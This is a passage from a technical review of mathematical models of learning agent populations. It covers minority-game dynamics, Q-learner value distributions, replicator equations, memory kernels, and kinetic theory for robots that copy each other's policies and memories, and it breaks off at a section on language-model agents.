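An agent's past choices affect it even in an infinite population. When the agent picks a side, it makes that side slightly more crowded, which lowers the score of the strategy it used. This direct effect is the term with t′ = t, where R is 1. The choice also slightly changes the other agents' scores, so some of them later choose differently, which affects the first agent's scores. The first agent's effect on any other agent is of order 1/√N, and so is that agent's effect on the first. The product is of order 1/N, but N agents contribute, so the total does not vanish as the population grows.

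Two functions determine both the kernel and the noise. The correlation C(t, t′) is the average of s(t)·s(t′), which measures how often agents are using the same strategy at both times. The response G(t, t′) says how much a small push to q at time t′ changes the average choice at a later time t. If these functions are written as matrices, with one row and one column for each time step, then

R = (1 + G)⁻¹ = 1 − G + G² − …

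and the covariance of the noise is R·D·Rᵀ, where each entry of D is 1 + C(t, t′) and Rᵀ is the transpose of R.

But C and G are themselves averages over the representative agent's histories. The solution must therefore be self-consistent, meaning that histories generated with a given C and G must yield the same C and G when averaged. Since no push can have an effect before it happens, one can build the solution forward from the first time step.

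The noise represents the market's own fluctuations, and its variance is twice σ², where σ² is measured relative to the random level. For α = 0.08 and agents with no initial preference, the equations give a variance equal to the random level at the start and 3.2 times that level after one update. The rough calculation for m = 3 showed the same crowding, with a variance about four times the random level.

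The representative agent in this equation has many possible histories, which reproduce the variety in the population, including agents that stay with one strategy and agents that keep switching. A mean-field approximation would instead describe an average agent. The equation's kernel depends on the solution itself, unlike the kernels for waiting times.

Above the critical α, Heimel and Coolen could calculate some long-run quantities exactly without following every time step. "Frozen" agents have a score difference that keeps growing, so they stop switching, while "fickle" agents have one that stays close to zero. The transition occurs at α = 0.3374, where the fraction of fickle agents equals α and about 66 percent of agents are frozen. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, had already solved the game by treating the agents as jointly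 minimising a single function, which gives the same critical value. The predicted fraction of frozen agents agreed closely with simulations of 4,000 agents above the transition.

Volatility is harder to calculate because it depends on short-term correlations as well as long-run averages. Heimel and Coolen approximate it by ignoring the effect of fickle agents' earlier choices on themselves. If φ is the fraction of frozen agents and k is the total response to a small push, added up over all later times, then

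σ² relative to random = (1 + φ)/[2(1 + k)²] + (1 − φ)/2

For α = 0.63, φ is 0.54 and k is 2.7, which gives the 2.7 agents in the table for m = 6. At the transition, k becomes infinite and σ² is 17 percent of the random level, or σ = 2.1 for 101 agents. The minimum is less sharp in a population this small, so the true volatility for m = 5 is probably higher.

The equations are exact for an infinite population, but they contain memory. Even with random information, to follow the population over time a modeller has to keep C and G for every pair of time steps, which is about half a million pairs for 1,000 steps.

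### Putting the real record back

The batch version cannot include a real record, because it averages over all possible records at every step. Coolen, in *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*, therefore went back to updating scores after every round. The representative agent's equation keeps the same form, but its kernel and noise now come from a second equation, for the market as a whole. Let A(t) be the imbalance between the two sides in round t. Then

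A(t) = φ(t) − ½η̃ Σ G(t, t′)·A(t′), summing only over earlier rounds t′ with the same record as round t

Here η̃ is the rate at which agents learn and φ(t) is random noise, correlated only between rounds that share a record. The market's past thus affects its present through earlier appearances of the current record. If the current record is 01101 and it last appeared two hundred rounds ago, that round directly affects the present one, but the round just before usually does not.

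Both equations are exact for an infinite population, but Coolen needed approximations to solve them. If correlations in the sequence of records die out in far fewer than N rounds, the real record affects the long-run quantities only through how often each record appears. This supports Challet and Marsili's argument. They had fitted a formula for the frequencies to simulations, whereas Coolen derived the frequencies from the model.

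In a simulation with 8,193 agents and α = 2, the standard deviation of these frequencies was 62 percent of their mean. Coolen's formula reproduced the shape of the distribution well when the distribution's width was taken from the simulation. When the theory also predicted the width, it was accurate near the transition but less accurate where the frequencies were very uneven. It also predicted the fraction of frozen agents well.

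The same memory can therefore affect one property of a population without affecting another. The transition occurs at the same α with real and random records, and the long-run quantities are equal at that point, but the fraction of frozen agents differs at higher α. Below the transition, Coolen's theory predicts that all records are equally frequent, so any remaining differences must involve changes over time or populations that never reach a steady state. This is compatible with the dependence that Ho and colleagues found, because volatility also includes short-term fluctuations.

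The record can matter more when agents differ in how much of it they see. Challet and Zhang mixed 1,001 agents with values of m from 1 to 10 and found that those with longer records won more often, although the advantage levelled off above about six rounds. Coolen notes that simulations with real and random records no longer agree in mixed populations. Even if random records reproduce the volatility of a uniform population, they may not predict which agents win in a mixed one.

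### Learning in complicated games

The same method can show whether learning settles down at all. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies two players who each choose among 50 moves, with payoffs drawn at random and then fixed. Both use a reinforcement learning rule that favours moves with high past payoffs and gradually forgets older payoffs. The representative unit is a single move, whose probability changes over time, rather than a single agent.

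In this theory, the kernel for a move's own past is proportional to the correlation between the two players' payoffs. If the payoffs are unrelated, that term disappears and only the self-consistent noise remains. The players' choices usually settled when one player's gain nearly equalled the other's loss and both players forgot past outcomes quickly. With unrelated payoffs and long memory, their choices usually followed cycles or chaotic paths, so small differences in the starting point could lead to very different behaviour later.

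Galla and Farmer calculated the boundary between the two regimes for an infinite number of moves, and it closely approximated their simulations. For a given correlation between payoffs, the boundary depends only on the ratio of how fast players forget to how strongly they favour better-scoring moves. Pooled results from experiments with people suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which can fall in the chaotic regime when the game is not zero-sum. Those experiments used games with few moves, so they are weak evidence about complicated games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the method to games with more than two players and again estimates where stable learning ends.

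## Agents that learn the value of their actions

The traders in the minority game score all their strategies after every round, including the ones they did not use. Many learning agents find out only the reward for what they actually did. The usual model of such agents is Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, an agent faces the same choice again and again and keeps one number for each action, its estimate of what that action is worth. After choosing action j and receiving a reward r, it sets

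q_j ← q_j + a(r − q_j)

so the estimate moves a fraction a of the way towards the new reward. The other estimates stay as they were.

The agent stores no list of past rewards, but its values depend on them. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) describes a value as a discounted history of rewards. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that a reward from k updates ago has weight a(1 − a)^k. If a = 0.1, each update multiplies the weight of older rewards by 0.9, and 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so a reward loses half its weight in about seven updates. The agent updates an action's value only when it chooses that action. If it chooses an action once every ten rounds, seven updates take about 70 rounds, so the value of a rarely chosen action can be badly out of date.

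The values determine the agent's policy. With two actions, a common choice is

x₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−β(q₁ − q₂)))

where x₁ is the probability of action 1 and β says how strongly the agent favours the better-valued action. Take β = 3 and two agents that have both just chosen action 1. One now values the actions at 1.0 and 0.2, the other at 0.6 and 0.5. The first will switch at the next step with probability 0.08 and the second with probability 0.43, although a head count of actions treats them as identical.

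Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* that recording each agent's policy would not be enough either. Suppose one agent values both actions at 1 and another values both at 0, so each agent picks either action with probability 0.5. Now both pick action 1 and receive 0.5. This reward is lower than the first agent's estimate, so its probability of picking action 1 again drops to 0.46. The second agent's probability rises to 0.54 because the reward is higher than it estimated.

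### Equal shares moving in opposite directions

The same thing can happen to a whole population. In one game in the 2022 paper, people choose between a Mac and a Windows computer. If a fraction X of the population uses a Mac, each Mac user receives 0.5 + X and each Windows user receives 1 − 1.5X, so a Mac is the better choice when more than 20 percent of people have one.

Suppose that 25 percent of agents use a Mac and the rest use Windows. A Mac then yields 0.75 and Windows yields 0.625. In one population, every agent values a Mac at −0.37 and Windows at 0. Both computers yield more than the agents expect, and the difference is larger for the Mac. But three quarters of the agents are trying Windows, so with a = 0.1 the average value of Windows rises by 0.047 in one step, while that of a Mac rises by only 0.028. As a result, the Mac share falls by about one percentage point. In a second population,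 every agent values a Mac at 0.53 and Windows at 0.90. The policies are the same as in the first population, but Windows now yields less than its many users expect, and the Mac share rises by about 1.5 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues saw such a reversal in simulations of 1,000 agents with varied initial values. About a quarter of the agents began with the Mac, more than the critical 20 percent, but the Mac's share fell for around 50 steps before rising. Lowering β, which made agents try the less-valued computer more often, eliminated the dip.

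### An equation for the distribution of values

To predict what happens next, a modeller needs to know how many agents hold each combination of values. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, derived an equation for this distribution. Let p(q, t) be the density of agents whose values are q = (q₁, q₂) at time t. They start from a master equation:

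∂p(q, t)/∂t = ∫ [T(q|q′)·p(q′, t) − T(q′|q)·p(q, t)] dq′

where T(q|q′) is the rate at which an agent with values q′ moves to q. As in the two-state example at the start, arrivals add to the density and departures reduce it. But this master equation follows the values of one randomly drawn agent, whereas the earlier one followed the whole population. In a very large population, the chance that a random agent has certain values equals the share of agents that have them.

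Learning moves values in small steps, which simplifies the integral. In one step, an agent with values q chooses action j with probability x_j(q), and q_j then changes by a(r_j − q_j). On average, q_j therefore moves at speed

v_j(q, t) = a·x_j(q)·[r_j(t) − q_j]

The number of agents in any small range of values changes only because some drift in across one edge and others drift out across the opposite one. This gives

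∂p/∂t = −∂(p·v₁)/∂q₁ − ∂(p·v₂)/∂q₂

The rewards depend on the share of the population choosing each action, which is the average of x_j(q) over the density, so the current density is enough to calculate how the density will change. The equation resembles the one for voters with continuous ages, except that all voters age at the same speed, whereas the speed at which a value changes depends on the agent's other values and on the population. Physicists use equations of this form for fluids, where matter flows but cannot jump. If agents could copy one another's values outright, their values would jump, and the modeller would have to return to the full master equation.

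The derivation requires a very large population in which all agents use the same learning rule with the same a and β. Rewards must depend only on an agent's own action and on the shares of the population choosing each action. Agents do not have to be randomly matched into pairs. *Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games*, a forerunner by Hu, Leung and Leung, uses that setting, with agents playing two-player games with one another. If each agent plays all the others, its average reward depends only on the population's shares, so the later equation covers that case too.

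The 2020 proof also assumes that agents with the same values receive the same reward, which isn't strictly true when they choose at random. The 2022 paper includes the random choice explicitly and lets the time between rounds and the size of each update shrink together. The random choices cause scatter proportional to the square of the update size, so the scatter vanishes in this limit and only the average drift remains.

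### Where the values settle

The drift stops when every value equals the actual reward. If the population reaches a steady state, all agents therefore end up with the same values, whatever they started with, and the share choosing action 1 satisfies

X₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This formula explains two results that Hu and colleagues reported in 2020. In their public goods game, defecting always pays 0.5 more than cooperating. With β = 2, the formula gives 73 percent defection, and they found that the population settled at around 70 percent. It settled there even though the game's only Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which no agent could gain by changing its action alone) is universal defection.

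The other result comes from an earlier version of the computer game, in which a Mac gives a higher payoff once a third of the population uses one. Starting from about 28 percent Mac users, agents using two other learning rules all moved to Windows, but Q-learners moved to the Mac. Hu and colleagues conclude that Q-learners are less sensitive to initial conditions. The formula suggests that this lower sensitivity depends on β. With β = 2, the value they used, the formula has only one solution, at 98 percent Mac users. With β = 4, a second stable solution appears at about 2 percent, and the starting values can then determine the outcome.

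### Comparisons with simulated learners

Hu and colleagues tested the 2020 equation with three learning rules in five set-ups of three games. For each set-up, they averaged 100 simulations of 1,000 agents and found that the average probability of an action agreed well with the prediction throughout. The hardest test used the bar problem on which the minority game is based. The crowding limit fell from 60 to 20 percent of the population at step 40 and rose to 50 percent at step 80, and the predictions still matched the simulations for all three learning rules. These comparisons are plots of averages with no measure of error, and an average over 100 runs doesn't show how far a single run can differ from the prediction. According to the 2022 paper, the method works with at least hundreds of agents but may be inaccurate with dozens, or when the distribution of values is not smooth.

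Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, did measure the error. Their agents interact only with their neighbours on a network, and the level of cooperation alters a shared resource, which alters the rewards. Their model simplifies the drift further by having every agent update each action's value at the population's average rate for that action. Even so, the predicted cooperation level typically differed from simulations by around 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error generally shrank in larger populations and when agents had more neighbours. Agreement was visibly worse on networks that linked agents to others nearby in space, probably because neighbours' choices were more strongly correlated.

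Having few partners also makes rewards noisy. If an agent keeps choosing an action whose reward has standard deviation σ, its value for that action eventually fluctuates with variance σ²·a/(2 − a). For a = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.23σ, whereas the drift equation predicts no lasting spread. *Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Leung, 2022) accounts for such noise with a Fokker–Planck equation, which adds a term that spreads out the density. With more limited interaction and less complete information, the population could settle on a qualitatively different outcome.

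Solving the equation also takes much more computation as the number of actions grows. A computer that divides each value into 100 steps has to track 10,000 combinations for two actions and ten billion for five.

### When the policy is enough

Some learners need no separate values. Under the Cross rule, named after the economist John Cross, an agent adjusts its policy directly. If it chooses action 1 and receives a reward r between 0 and 1, then x₁ moves a fraction θr of the way towards 1. If it chooses action 2, x₁ moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. Averaging over the two choices, the expected change in x₁ is

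x₁·θr₁(1 − x₁) − (1 − x₁)·θr₂x₁ = θ·x₁(1 − x₁)(r₁ − r₂)

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this kind converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(r₁ − r₂)

Biologists use this equation for a population of two types, where x₁ is the share of one type and the rewards are rates of reproduction. Here x₁ is the probability that a single agent chooses action 1. The limit comes from shrinking θ toward zero while fitting 1/θ rounds into each unit of time.

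The agent's history then affects its future only through x₁, for two reasons. First, the Cross rule calculates the new policy from the old policy and the latest reward, so the policy is the agent's entire memory for any θ. Second, slow learning removes the effect of luck. Suppose both actions always pay 1 and x₁ starts at 0.5. After one unit of time, the standard deviation of x₁ across agents is about 0.5√θ, which is 5 percentage points for θ = 0.01 (100 rounds) and 0.5 points for θ = 0.0001 (10,000 rounds). As θ approaches 0, this spread vanishes, and all agents with the same policy that face the same rewards follow the same path.

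In the limit, the result holds over any fixed stretch of time, but at a given θ it does not hold forever. In this example the replicator equation keeps x₁ at 0.5 forever, while a Cross learner's x₁ wanders until the learner is locked into one action. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, shows that three other models with the same replicator limit can behave very differently when their steps are not tiny.

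Describing a population of Cross learners with different policies still requires a distribution over those policies. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, derived the equation for how its density changes, with the replicator equation as a special case. The average of x₁ changes in proportion to the average of x₁(1 − x₁). If everyone has x₁ = 0.5, the average of x₁(1 − x₁) is 0.25. If half have 0.1 and half have 0.9, it is 0.09, so the average of x₁ is still 0.5 but changes about a third as fast. If half have 0 and half have 1, no one's policy ever changes. According to *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019), in games with a mixed equilibrium, where each action has a positive probability, the average policy reaches the equilibrium but individual policies generally do not.

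Q-learning reduces to a policy equation only if agents update all their values at the same speed. In that case d(q₁ − q₂)/dt = a[(r₁ − r₂) − (q₁ − q₂)], and the formula for x₁ turns the difference in values into a function of the policy alone:

dx₁/dt = a·x₁(1 − x₁)[β(r₁ − r₂) − ln(x₁/(1 − x₁))]

The logarithm represents exploration, which pushes the agent back towards choosing evenly. In ordinary Q-learning, however, each action's value changes at a rate proportional to the probability of choosing that action. The difference q₁ − q₂ then changes at rate a[x₁(r₁ − q₁) − x₂(r₂ − q₂)]. This rate depends on the values themselves, so they cannot be eliminated.

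Researchers have often applied the policy equation to ordinary Q-learners despite the mismatch between them. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, recount that Kaisers and Tuyls noticed this mismatch in 2010 and changed the algorithm to fit the equation. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning takes larger steps for rarely chosen actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the replicator limit for this learner. Agents that collect a batch of rewards under a fixed policy before each update also fit the equation, but only with batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds.

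The difference can be large. In one of the 2022 comparisons, the rewards changed after ten steps, and the replicator model predicted that the population would adopt one computer, but in all 100 simulations the population adopted the other. Goll and colleagues studied two Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Under some conditions, the pair cooperates for so long that its behavior appears to have settled. An equation that tracks all four action values shows that this cooperation is temporary. An agent that mostly cooperates seldom updates its value for defecting, so a low estimate can persist for a long time.

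### Other ways to forget

A fixed learning rate is one way to weight past experiences. The table gives the weight of an experience relative to the most recent one under four kinds of memory.

| Experiences since then | List of the last 10 | Fixed rate, a = 0.1 | Plain average | Power law, 1/√age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00003 | 1 | 0.10 |

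A finite list can be treated exactly if its entries take only a few values. *Statistical mechanics approach to a reinforcement learning model with memory* (Lipowski, Gontarek and Ausloos, 2008) studies two players that each store the other's last l moves, rather than rewards. A player whose memory contains n cooperative moves cooperates with probability 1 − e^(−bn/l), where b is a constant. For l = 2, the two memories together have 16 possible states, which symmetry reduces to 10. The master equation over these states matched simulations perfectly.

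Lipowski and colleagues also tried a simpler approximation, which treats the moves in a window as independent of one another. For l = 2 and b = 2, cooperation dies out, but the approximation predicts that the players will go on cooperating 66 percent of the time. Cooperation dies out because chance eventually fills both windows with defections, and after that neither player ever cooperates again. Successive moves are not independent, because each player responds to moves that were themselves responses to its own. The approximation was much better for windows of 24 moves, where a run of defections long enough to end cooperation is very rare. For windows that long, the exact equation would have 2⁴⁸ states, or about 280 trillion.

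If the learning rate decreases with experience, the agent's state must include how much experience it has. When an agent uses a = 1/k for the kth reward from an action, the action's value is the average of all k rewards. Suppose two agents value an action at 0.5, one after 10 trials and the other after 1,000, and each then receives a reward of 1. The first agent's value rises by 0.045 and the second's by 0.0005, so the value alone doesn't determine how either will respond. With two actions, the density needs four variables, two values and two counts.

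The problem is simpler if every agent uses a = 1/t in round t, regardless of its past actions. Elapsed time is then the same for everyone, so the density needs no extra variables. In the drift equation, the population passes through the same sequence of states as it would with a fixed rate, but agents learn as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. This assumes the game doesn't change. If an action's reward jumps to a new level, an agent with a plain average of 1,000 rewards needs another 1,000 rewards to move halfway there, while one with a fixed rate of 0.1 needs about seven. But the plain average becomes less noisy as rewards accumulate.

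Lubashevsky and Kanemoto (2009), in *Scale-free memory model for multiagent reinforcement learning*, explain that under exponential forgetting, the weight e^(−(t − t′)/T) of an event at time t′ is its weight at any intermediate time multiplied by a factor that is the same for all events before that time. One current value can therefore replace everything that happened before. Power-law forgetting cannot be summarised in this way, but they argue that it suits people, for whom the difference between a day ago and a week ago matters more than the difference between a month and a day ago and a month and a week ago.

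Under a power law, old experiences fade more slowly than recent ones. Suppose weights fall as 1/√age, and one agent received a reward of 1 one step ago while another received a reward of 3 nine steps ago. Both rewards now contribute 1. Sixteen steps later, the first contributes 0.24 and the second 0.60. The modeller must therefore keep the whole history since learning began. Lubashevsky and Kanemoto write this as a fractional differential equation, in which the derivative contains a memory kernel, and they note that it no longer reduces to replicator equations.

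How agents forget can determine whether their learning settles. In an analysis of two or three agents playing rock-paper-scissors, a tie earned a small reward ε and each past experience was weighted in proportion to 1/age^(1 − γ). Choosing all three moves equally often is stable only if γ is below (2/π)·arctan(√3/ε). For ε = 0.25 the limit is 0.909, at which a tenfold increase in age reduces an experience's weight by only 19 percent. Agents that never forget (γ = 1) would not settle, but slight forgetting is enough. The result comes from equations that average over the agents' random choices, not from simulated learners.

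A few exponential averages that fade at different speeds can approximate the power law well over a limited range. No finite set reproduces it exactly, because any such sum eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, while a power law shrinks by a smaller and smaller fraction. Five averages with time constants of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps and suitable weights match 1/√age to within about 6 percent for ages from 1 to 1,000 steps. With two actions, each agent then has ten variables, which is easy to simulate but far too many for a density on a grid.

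## Small robots that copy each other's behaviour and memory

A Q-learner's values change in small steps, but robots that learn by copying can change abruptly. When a robot meets a more successful one, it may copy the other's policy and memory, so its own past no longer explains either.

*Kinetic theory of decentralized learning for smart active matter* (Jung, Ozawa and Bertin, 2025) derived equations for such a population, and *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) extended them. Kinetic theory normally predicts how a gas behaves from collisions between pairs of molecules. Here, pairs of robots comparing their results take the place of colliding molecules.

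### Three variables for each robot

Each robot has a physical state S, such as the direction it is facing, a memory M and a policy P. The memory follows

dM/dt = λ[G(S) − M]

where G(S) is what the robot observes, for instance its own velocity. This is an exponential average, like a Q-learner's value with a fixed learning rate, and it reaches back over a time of about 1/λ. The policy here is one or more numbers that control how the robot moves, such as its speed.

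A robot calculates its reward R from its memory. If the goal is for robots to move at velocity V, the reward can be R(M) = −(M − V)². When robots 1 and 2 compare rewards, robot 1 becomes the teacher with probability

½(1 + tanh[α(R₁ − R₂)])

and otherwise robot 2 does. The constant α sets how much a difference in reward matters. If α(R₁ − R₂) is 0.5, robot 1 is the teacher 73 percent of the time. The student replaces both its policy and its memory with the teacher's. If it took only the policy, its reward would for a while reflect the policy it had just given up. Policies also undergo small random changes, or mutations, which keep some variety in the population.

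Let f(S, M, P, t) be the density of robots with a given physical state, memory and policy. It changes according to

∂f/∂t = motion + λ ∂/∂M[(M − G(S))·f] + D ∂²f/∂P² + copying

The motion term describes how robots turn and move under their present policies. The second term shifts each robot's memory towards what it is observing. The third spreads policies out through mutations of strength D. The last has the form of a master equation, with arrivals minus departures:

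copying = ∫∫ [W(M, P|M′, P′)·f(S, M′, P′) − W(M′, P′|M, P)·f(S, M, P)] dM′ dP′

W(M′, P′|M, P) is the rate at which a robot with memory M and policy P switches to M′ and P′. It equals k·f₀(M′, P′) times the probability that the other robot is the teacher, where k is the rate at which a robot takes part in comparisons and f₀ is the density of memories and policies regardless of physical state. The physical state S is the same in both terms because copying does not turn a robot around. Multiplying f by f₀ is a mean-field approximation because it treats the two robots as independent, even if one recently copied the other.

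### Reducing the equation to policies alone

The first step is to add up over all physical states. The motion term disappears, because turning does not directly change a robot's memory or policy. Jung and colleagues also assume that α is small enough to replace tanh[α(R₁ − R₂)] with α(R₁ − R₂). This leaves

∂f₀/∂t = λ ∂/∂M[(M − g)·f₀] + c[R(M) − ⟨R⟩]·f₀ + D ∂²f₀/∂P²

where g is the average observation of robots with memory M and policy P, ⟨R⟩ is the population's average reward, and c = kα is the effective copying rate. If the observations contain very rapid noise, another term spreads out the memories.

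Adding up over memories gives an equation for φ(P), the distribution of policies:

∂φ/∂t = c[R_eff(P) − ⟨R⟩]·φ + D ∂²φ/∂P²

This is a replicator equation with mutations. Policies with above-average rewards spread, and the others decline. The effective reward R_eff(P) is the average reward of all robots with policy P. Models of evolution usually take such a function as given, but here it follows from how the robots move and remember.

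R_eff still depends on the distribution of memories, so the equation needs a closure. Let μ(P) and s²(P) be the mean and variance of memory among robots with policy P. If the variance is small,

R_eff(P) ≈ R(μ) + ½s²·R″(μ)

where R″ is the curvature of the reward function. Suppose that the target velocity is 2, and that half the robots with some policy remember 1.5 and half remember 2.5. Their mean memory is exactly on target, but each has a reward of −0.25. The correction gives the same figure, ½ × 0.25 × (−2). It is exact for any quadratic reward, however large the variance.

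The mean and variance follow their own equations (leaving out rapid noise and the small effect of mutations):

∂μ/∂t = λ(ḡ − μ) + c·Cov(M, R)

∂s²/∂t = 2λ[Cov(M, g) − s²] + c·Cov((M − μ)², R)

The covariances are taken over robots with the same policy, and ḡ is the average of g over those robots. The terms with λ describe how memories move towards observations. The terms with c arise because robots pass on memories that lead to high rewards. If memories have a Gaussian distribution, μ and s² are enough to calculate the covariances with R. For example, Cov(M, R) is s² times the average slope of the reward function.

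When memory changes much faster than copying spreads policies, the terms with c are negligible. The memories for each policy then settle before the mix of policies changes, much as voters' ages settle before opinions shift in the reduced model of ageing. Jung and Bertin (2026) start from this separation in *Collective adaptation to time-dependent targets for active Brownian particles*. They replace memory with the average observation under each policy, which makes the derivation much shorter.

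### Why robots settle below their target

In one of the 2026 models, a force F pushes robots along a line, and each robot's policy is its mobility b. Its average velocity is bF, so a robot with b = V/F is exactly on target on average. But the robot is also subject to random jostling of strength T, which affects more mobile robots more. An exponential average of this velocity has mean bF and variance λTb. With the quadratic reward, the effective reward is therefore

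R_eff(b) = −(bF − V)² − λTb

Setting its slope to zero gives the best mobility:

b* = V/F − λT/(2F²)

With F = 1, V = 2 and T = 0.1, the best mobility is 1.95 if memory lasts one unit of time (λ = 1), and 1.5 if it lasts a tenth of that. Robots with these mobilities fall short of the target on average, but their memories fluctuate less than those of robots that hit it, which more than makes up for the miss. Longer memories average out more of the jostling, so the best robots miss by less.

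If policies also have a Gaussian distribution, with mean m and variance v, the equation for φ becomes

dm/dt = −2cF²·v·(m − b*)

dv/dt = 2D − 2cF²·v²

The mean moves at a speed proportional to the variance, so a population whose members all have the same policy cannot learn until mutations create differences. For c = 0.01 and D = 0.0005, the variance v settles at 0.22, and the mean then approaches b* over about 220 units of time. Quadrupling D would halve this time but double the variance. Jung and colleagues call this trade-off an uncertainty relation.

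Jung and colleagues simulated 2,000 such robots. For several memory lengths, both equations matched the results very well, including the shortfall from the target.

### Tests with slow copying

The 2025 simulations included 10,000 microswimmers that adjusted how erratically they turned in order to reach an average velocity of 0.85. Memory lasted one unit of time, and each swimmer began a round of comparisons with its neighbours about every 100 units. The average policy and its variance followed the predicted curves. Jung and colleagues fitted their formula for the variance to the simulated data and obtained a mutation strength of 0.094, compared with a true value of 0.1.

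They also simulated 10,000 robots that slowed down in bright light and adjusted how strongly they did so (their sensitivity), with the amount of light they remembered as their reward. The best sensitivity was 1.09. Rewards fell more steeply below this value than above it, so with mutations the average settled above 1.09. The theory predicted the final average well, but it predicted faster learning than the simulation showed because its approximation to the reward curve was too steep at high sensitivities.

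A 2026 test by Jung and colleagues shows how much the spread of policies matters. They simulated self-propelled robots, 16,000 of them, with an average mobility of 3, when the best mobility was 2. Mobility initially had a variance of 1 in one population and was exactly 3 for every robot in the other. The formulas imply that the first population closes half the gap between average and best mobility in 25 units of time, and the second in about 1,470. The simulations matched the predicted curves in both cases.

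In another test, the robots could also adjust the strength of their own random propulsion. Their reward depended only on average velocity along one axis, but random propulsion makes memories fluctuate, which lowers the effective reward. The robots learned to reduce their random propulsion almost to zero. The theory predicted this well, though it was not wholly independent of the simulations, because Jung and colleagues had used them to choose the shape of the distribution of propulsion strengths.

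Populations that learn by copying also lag behind a moving target. Jung and Bertin find that when the target oscillates at angular frequency ω, the product of ω and the learning time determines the size and delay of the population's response. In the worked example, if the target velocity completed a cycle every 1,400 units of time, the population's response would swing 71 percent as widely as the target and lag it by an eighth of a cycle. If the target velocity rotates, the population can lose track of it altogether.

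### When copying is as fast as memory

Copying memories too quickly makes rewards a less reliable guide to which policies work. A robot with a poor policy may have a memory close to the target by chance. Other robots then copy both the policy and the memory, and if they pass these on before making enough observations of their own, the misleading memory spreads. Memories then move towards the target whatever the policy.

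Jung and colleagues tested this with the self-propelled robots by raising c from 0.2 to 1 and then 5, with λ = 1. Learning began quickly, stalled while copying distorted the memories, and resumed only as robots gathered new observations. Faster copying did not bring the population to the target sooner. At c = 5, the average had still not properly reached the target after 5,000 units of time, and results varied greatly between runs. Many populations split into two groups with different policies, which a single Gaussian cannot describe, and the theory no longer matched the simulations well.

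Chance may have added to these differences between runs. The published settings imply that α was about 0.01, so a robot with a reward higher by 1 became the teacher only 50.5 percent of the time. At the highest copying rate, each robot adopted another's policy about 250 times per unit of time, mostly at random. In a well-mixed population of 16,000, random copying at that rate would by itself remove most of the initial variety within 100 units of time. The averaged equations omit this random loss of variety, as they do in the voter model.

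The theory did better with the jostled robots from the worked example, this time with T = 1. It includes the terms with c and assumes that memories have settled for each policy. The resulting effective reward peaks at a mobility of 1.5 when copying is very slow, 1.4 at c = 0.1, 1.1 at c = 1 and 0.7 at c = 10, although a mobility of 2 would put the robots on target. The simulated long-run averages matched these predictions. The simulated path towards them also matched well except at c = 10, where learning was slower than predicted. Overlapping time scales can therefore change what the population learns even when the equations remain accurate.

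### If robots keep their own memories

Jung and colleagues repeated the last set of simulations with students that copied only the policy. The copying rate then no longer affected the long-run mobility, but it still affected the time needed to reach it, which was shortest at about c = 1. Good policies take longer to spread when copying is slower, and when it is faster, robots probably change policy so often that their memories rarely reflect their current policy.

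The equation for φ keeps the same form, but the equations for memory become much harder to use. A robot that has just switched to policy P still has a memory formed under its previous policy. The average memory for P therefore depends on the memories of robots with every other policy, and on how many of them are switching. Jung and colleagues showed that these effects vanish when nearly all robots have the same policy, which explains the long-run result, but they did not solve the equations for the learning process. If memory updates fast enough compared with copying, whether robots also copy memory makes little difference.

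### Which assumptions matter

The Gaussian assumption is better justified for memories than for policies. A memory that averages many independent fluctuations should be close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. No similar argument applies to policies, and the populations that split in two show how the assumption can fail. One can solve the equation for φ numerically without assuming Gaussian policies, but then two numbers are no longer enough to describe the population.

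The 2026 theory also assumes that robots are spread evenly and that conditions are the same everywhere. The 2025 version can relax these assumptions. In a test with 100,000 microswimmers and a target velocity that varied from place to place, it correctly predicted how far the swimmers' speeds lagged behind the local target.

Replacing the tanh with a straight line is harder to justify for real robots, which often copy the better performer almost every time. The straight line was accurate in the microswimmer test, even with α = 10, because the rewards were so similar. For two swimmers with rewards one standard deviation above and below the initial average, α times the difference in reward is about 0.22, and tanh(0.22) is also about 0.22.

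None of these comparisons tests the assumption that robots do not collide, because the simulations also leave out collisions. The experiments that inspired the theory depended on collisions. Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues (2021), in *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots*, had 64 small robots search for a lit area that was too small to hold them all. Each robot had one of two flexible shells. The two kinds of robot moved at about the same speed when alone, but one kind slid along whatever it hit and the other pushed against it. Crowds of the two kinds behaved very differently, and in simulations of up to 8,192 robots, the shell mattered more in larger swarms. In such a crowd, the effective reward for a policy also depends on where the other robots are and what they are doing.

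## Language-model agents with no memory, or only a word list

A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed while it is in use, so the past can affect an agent built on the model only through its prompt, the text the model receives before each reply. If the prompt describes only the present, the agent is memoryless. Nobody can write down the rule such an agent follows, but a modeller can measure how often it makes each choice.

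### A switching law for agents that see everyone

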